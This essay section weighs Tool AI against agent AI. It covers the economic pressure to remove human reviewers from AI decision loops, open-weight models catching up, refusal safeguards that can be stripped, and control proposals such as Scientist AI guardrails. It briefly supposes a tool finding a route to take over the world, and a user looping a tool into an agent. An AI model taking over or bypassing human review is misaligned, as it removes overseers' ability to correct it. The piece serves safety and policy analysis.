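Some researchers think that if people are going to build agents, building them around a language model is a good way to do it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, argued in 2023 that such agents are much easier to align than other kinds. The model does most of the reasoning, but separate files hold the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary language. In one experiment, an agent of this kind lived in a simulated town, began the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking other residents for their votes.

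The designers of an agent like this can state its goal in a sentence instead of turning it into a numerical reward, which an AI might earn in some way they never intended. They can also read in its files why the agent acted as it did. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini took an earlier estimate of roughly 10 percent for the chance of a misalignment catastrophe if AGI is built, and argued that agents of this kind should lower such estimates by about a factor of ten. Christiano called them "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems", partly because a person would approve of each step. He also expected them to reach a given level of ability with weaker models.

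If they are right, turning a tool into an agent need not bring back all the danger that Karnofsky hoped to avoid. But their argument depends on the readable parts determining much of what the agent does. Christiano himself thought that progress on such agents would have little relevance to systems that developers optimise from end to end, and the results from *Orchard* suggest that much of an agent's competence comes from training the model as an agent. After such training, the loop and the files are still readable, but they explain less of the agent's behaviour.

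The argument also concerns only misalignment, since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explicitly set aside catastrophes that people cause on purpose. An agent that faithfully pursues the goal written in its file will do so even if the person who wrote it intends harm.

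## Whether people will make the change, and whether they can be stopped

The fifth premise of the misuse objection is that some people will turn tools into agents, for speed or for power. This is a prediction about what people will choose, since nobody has to make the change, however easy it becomes.

### Rivals and the cost of waiting

In May 2011 Tallinn asked Karnofsky to imagine several groups that each had a Google Maps AGI. Tallinn thought every group would be under enormous strategic pressure to improve its system's predictions, sabotage its rivals and reduce the time its system sat idle, such as when it was waiting for a person. During that wait a person reads the plan and decides whether to follow it, so a group that eliminates the wait has built an agent.

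In his published emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky agreed about the pressure, especially to sabotage, but doubted that it mattered. He still expected the first reckless owner to win, because a one-day head start would be decisive. If he were greedy and in that position, he wrote, he might let the program rewrite its own prediction function repeatedly, but only until it found a fast and reliable way to take over the world. The program would then display the plan to him.

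If he was right, Tallinn's race is unlikely, but only because one reckless person would already have taken over with a tool. If a head start is worth less than he thought, the race becomes plausible again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a situation much closer to Tallinn's, in which companies and countries compete fiercely and the competition favours more autonomous systems.

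Branwen turned this pressure into arithmetic in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the more engineers speed up one step of a process, the more the total time depends on the other steps. If human review takes up a share h of each cycle, removing it multiplies the speed by 1/(1 − h):

| Share of each cycle spent on human review | Speed after removing the review |
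|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times as fast |
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 10 times as fast |
| 99% | 100 times as fast |

Branwen gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer causes half of the delay in each decision. While the overseer stays, the firm can at most double its trading speed, however fast the program becomes. Branwen considers this a crippling disadvantage.

The speedup from removing people grows as AI improves. Suppose a system takes nine hours to produce a plan and a reviewer takes another nine to check it. Removing the reviewer cuts the cycle from 18 hours to nine, which makes it twice as fast. If a better system produces the plan in one hour, removing the reviewer cuts the cycle from ten hours to one, which makes it ten times as fast. A firm that adopts the better system but keeps its reviewer completes the cycle less than twice as fast as before, even though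 the system is nine times as fast.

Reviewers may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. Branwen writes that from about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

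The same formula shows where people can keep the review without losing much time. If a drug trial lasts six months and reading the AI's proposal takes a day, removing the reader saves about half a percent of the time. The pressure to remove the reader is strongest in fields like trading and war, where seconds count and an unchecked mistake can do a lot of damage. Reviewers there can save time by only glancing at each plan, but then they do little more than stand ready to switch the AI off.

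Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose what to learn from. A dataset of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, whereas an arm that tries its best guess, sees the result and tries again can learn to grip. The gains that *Orchard* measured came from training a model to act, although language models may get most of their knowledge from predicting a fixed body of text.

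Developers have mostly behaved as Branwen predicted, starting with the first scaffolds in 2023. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies are now deliberately making their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. The fifth premise requires only that some people do this, so it is probably the best supported of the five.

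### Karnofsky's reply to the race for power

Several people had put this argument to Karnofsky before he published his 2012 essay. He answered that it is conventional wisdom that letting a computer act in the world is extremely dangerous unless one is very sure it will be helpful. A programmer who launched an agent anyway, hoping to gain power, would be acting out of shortsighted greed. Such a person would have no more patience for Friendly AI theory than for ordinary testing, since both would slow the project down. He thought the appropriate remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

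This was a good reply to the Singularity Institute, although events have weakened it. Companies now routinely launch agents, and they also use techniques from alignment research. Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that training on people's ratings of a model's answers works surprisingly well, though anyone can get around it with modest effort. People in a hurry will apparently adopt a safety technique if it also makes the product better.

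Karnofsky in effect concedes the main point of the misuse objection. Tool AI was supposed to be safe because of how its makers built it, but he now needs somebody to police what other people build. His measures also miss the danger he had described to Tallinn a year earlier. The greedy owner in that scenario never launches an agent, so security would have to cover the tool as well.

He could fairly answer that every dangerous technology needs some policing, and that stopping a launch is easier than writing a Friendly utility function. Whether this answers the misuse objection depends on how well the policing works.

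### Limits on access

The most direct way to keep a tool from malicious users is to let only trusted people use it. A company can do this while the model stays on its own servers, because the company can check who users are and revoke their access. The protection lasts until somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

Open-weight models now take months to match scores that closed models reached earlier. Raschka (2026) measured this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, an American ban on open-weight releases would not have changed the 93-day gap.

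The gap appears to be wider in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two recent open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

General benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On an index that merges many tests, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

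Even a few months would help if defenders used them well, for example to repair weak software before attackers had the same tools. But the repairs can help attackers too. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received the update. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep offensive AI in well-meaning hands, and he agreed.

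Each open release lets anyone with enough hardware run a model that only a vetted few could use before. With that many people able to run it, even a tiny risk from each adds up, so restricting access delays misuse more than it prevents it.

It also gives the few who keep access a great deal of power. If a week's lead is enough to take control, as Karnofsky guessed, three months of exclusive use would be more than enough, and everyone else would have to rely on still being able to restrain the people who had it. Aguirre sees an acute tension, because open release spreads power but also lets anyone strip out the safety measures. He would restrict releases much as governments restrict the details of nuclear technology. But he expects any level of AI capability to spread eventually, since it is useful software, and he thinks people will need robust defences that they do not have yet.

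### Tools that refuse

A check could be added between Karnofsky's two steps, calculate and report. Bostrom suggested one in a passage that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes. An oracle could refuse to answer whenever it predicts that its answer would have consequences that are catastrophic by some "rough-and-ready criteria". A tool that predicts what a plan would lead to can already do much of what this check requires.

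The harm a plan does often depends more on the user than on the plan itself. A doctor and a poisoner might ask the same question about how a nerve agent affects the body. To treat them differently, the tool has to infer each person's intent from a few lines of text that either could have written. Refusing both would deny the doctor a useful answer, while answering both would fail to stop the poisoner.

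Somebody also has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Overthrowing a government may be a catastrophe if a general plans it but a liberation if the citizens do. A dictator who owned the tool could write the criteria so that it helped him and refused his opponents. This brings back the question of whose values the machine should have, which Karnofsky hoped to avoid by giving it none.

The problem of specifying what people want still arises for a tool that must refuse harmful requests, but in a milder form. The tool needs a list of forbidden outcomes, which is much shorter than the full account of what people want that a Friendly AI would need. Its mistakes are also easier to survive. If it wrongly refuses, the user goes without an answer, and if it wrongly agrees, somebody still has to carry out the plan. An agent with the wrong utility function may carry out its own plan before anybody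 notices the error.

The practical weakness of refusal is that people can remove it. Aguirre thinks regulators should assume that if a safeguard on a widely available model can be removed, somebody will remove it. Some models barely have this safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses. The model refused none of them, although it was only a few months behind the leading closed models in ability. So refusal, like limits on access, protects people only while the developer controls the model.

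### Aguirre's limits on autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to stop companies from building AGI and to encourage tools instead. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He uses "Tool AI" more broadly than Karnofsky did, for any AI that stays controllable because it lacks at least one of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it can qualify.

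Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and an AGI to a pet tiger. The chainsaw isn't safe, but unlike the tiger, it isn't inherently unsafe. His example of misuse is a chemical weapon. A rich criminal who wants one today could try to hire a team of chemists, but would have to find them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A powerful tool would provide the same skill and do whatever the criminal asked. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough if companies manage access responsibly. His overall answer to whether people can manage such tools is "a clear...maybe".

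He limited this optimism to tools about as capable as the leading systems of March 2025. By Raschka's measure, open-weight models passed that level long ago.

One of his proposals would apply to both tools and agents. He would cap the computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total and 10²⁰ per second, and build the controls into the chips, which only a few companies make. The speed limit would also weaken Branwen's argument. It would limit how short the AI's part of each cycle could get, so human review would take up a smaller share of the total time and firms would gain less by removing it.

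The limit on total operations would become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study in which image-recognition programs needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance. If all AI improved at that rate, then after five years 10²⁷ operations would achieve what takes nearly 10²⁹ today. He accepts that the cap might have to be lowered over time, or replaced by rules based on what a system can do.

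Aguirre relies on the courts to discourage autonomy itself. Developers of a system with all three dangerous properties would be liable for any harm it did, even if they had not been negligent, and in some cases would face criminal charges. Developers of a passive system could claim a "safe harbor" and stay under ordinary rules. This would give companies a reason to prefer tools, which they have always lacked.

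But this scheme would reward companies for building passive, general and highly capable systems, the kind that the misuse objection is about. Aguirre partly allows for this by proposing stricter rules for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive, which means regulating a system's expertise as well as whether it acts.

He also admits that it may be hard to make a very general and capable AI that people cannot easily turn autonomous. He suggests that developers could train systems with weakened planning abilities or build oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Karnofsky's tool exists to answer such questions, so either change would make it much less useful, and competitors would have a good reason not to make the same change.

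### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, proposes a design that leaves out agency more thoroughly. In his Scientist AI, a world model generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Training fits the system to a fixed set of data and never rewards it for changing anything in the world. The system also starts afresh with each question, so it always gives the same answer to the same question and builds up no memory in which a goal could persist.

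The system can still help with research. It proposes the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, people run them, and the results go into the data for the next round. The experiments take up much of the time in such a cycle, so human review adds relatively little delay.

Bengio and colleagues intend the design to prevent accidental loss of control and write that preventing misuse will take further measures. They also explain how a malicious user could turn the system into an agent. The user asks how to reach a goal, such as building a dangerous new weapon, acts on the answer, and keeps telling the system what happens next. This is Tallinn's loop again, with the user supplying the memory that the designers left out. Bengio and colleagues accept that, even without the loop, asking for plans of action could bring back some of the risks of agents.

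Their technical remedy is to use one copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail on another, or on an agent. The guardrail estimates the probability that an output would violate at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and blocks the output if that probability is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 1 percent, for example, it would block a plan with an estimated 5 percent chance of breaking the rule but allow one with a 0.2 percent chance.

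This improves on ordinary refusal because people don't have to agree on a single reading of the rule. They still have to write the rule and choose the threshold. A strict threshold blocks more useful work, which gives operators a reason to loosen it. A malicious user who has a copy of the system can leave the guardrail off. Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for security around the system and for laws, much as Karnofsky did in 2012.

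Their best answer to the fifth premise is political. They believe only global coordination can end the race to build agents, and they hope coordination will be easier if people can get many of the benefits of AI without agents. On this view, people with a good tool would give up less under a ban on agents, so governments would be more likely to agree to one.

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, considers the same policy of restricting agents and promoting tools. It raises the objection that people will build agents anyway, because machine-learning researchers love making things. Every improvement in tools would then add to an "overhang", a stock of planning ability that the first powerful agent could use immediately. One possible conclusion is to speed up research on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while those tools are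 still weak.

That would be a reckless policy unless agents really are inevitable, since it gives up the chance of a ban to limit the harm if one fails. But if a ban eventually fails after the world has spent years perfecting tools, the world will face a more capable agent than it would have otherwise.

### Other safety plans

People who break the rules are a problem for approaches besides tool AI. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone who has an aligned AGI could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent, and that doing so would be trivial. The danger "seems omnipresent", so it is hardly an argument against any one line of alignment research. Karnofsky's remark about greedy programmers also applies to any safety technique that takes extra time, because somebody in a race will be tempted to skip it.

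The main exception is a plan in which the first powerful AI stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. A Friendly agent might do that on its own, whereas a tool could do it only if people used it to impose the ban. But whoever launched such an agent would be risking everything on its values, and Karnofsky proposed tool AI to avoid that risk.
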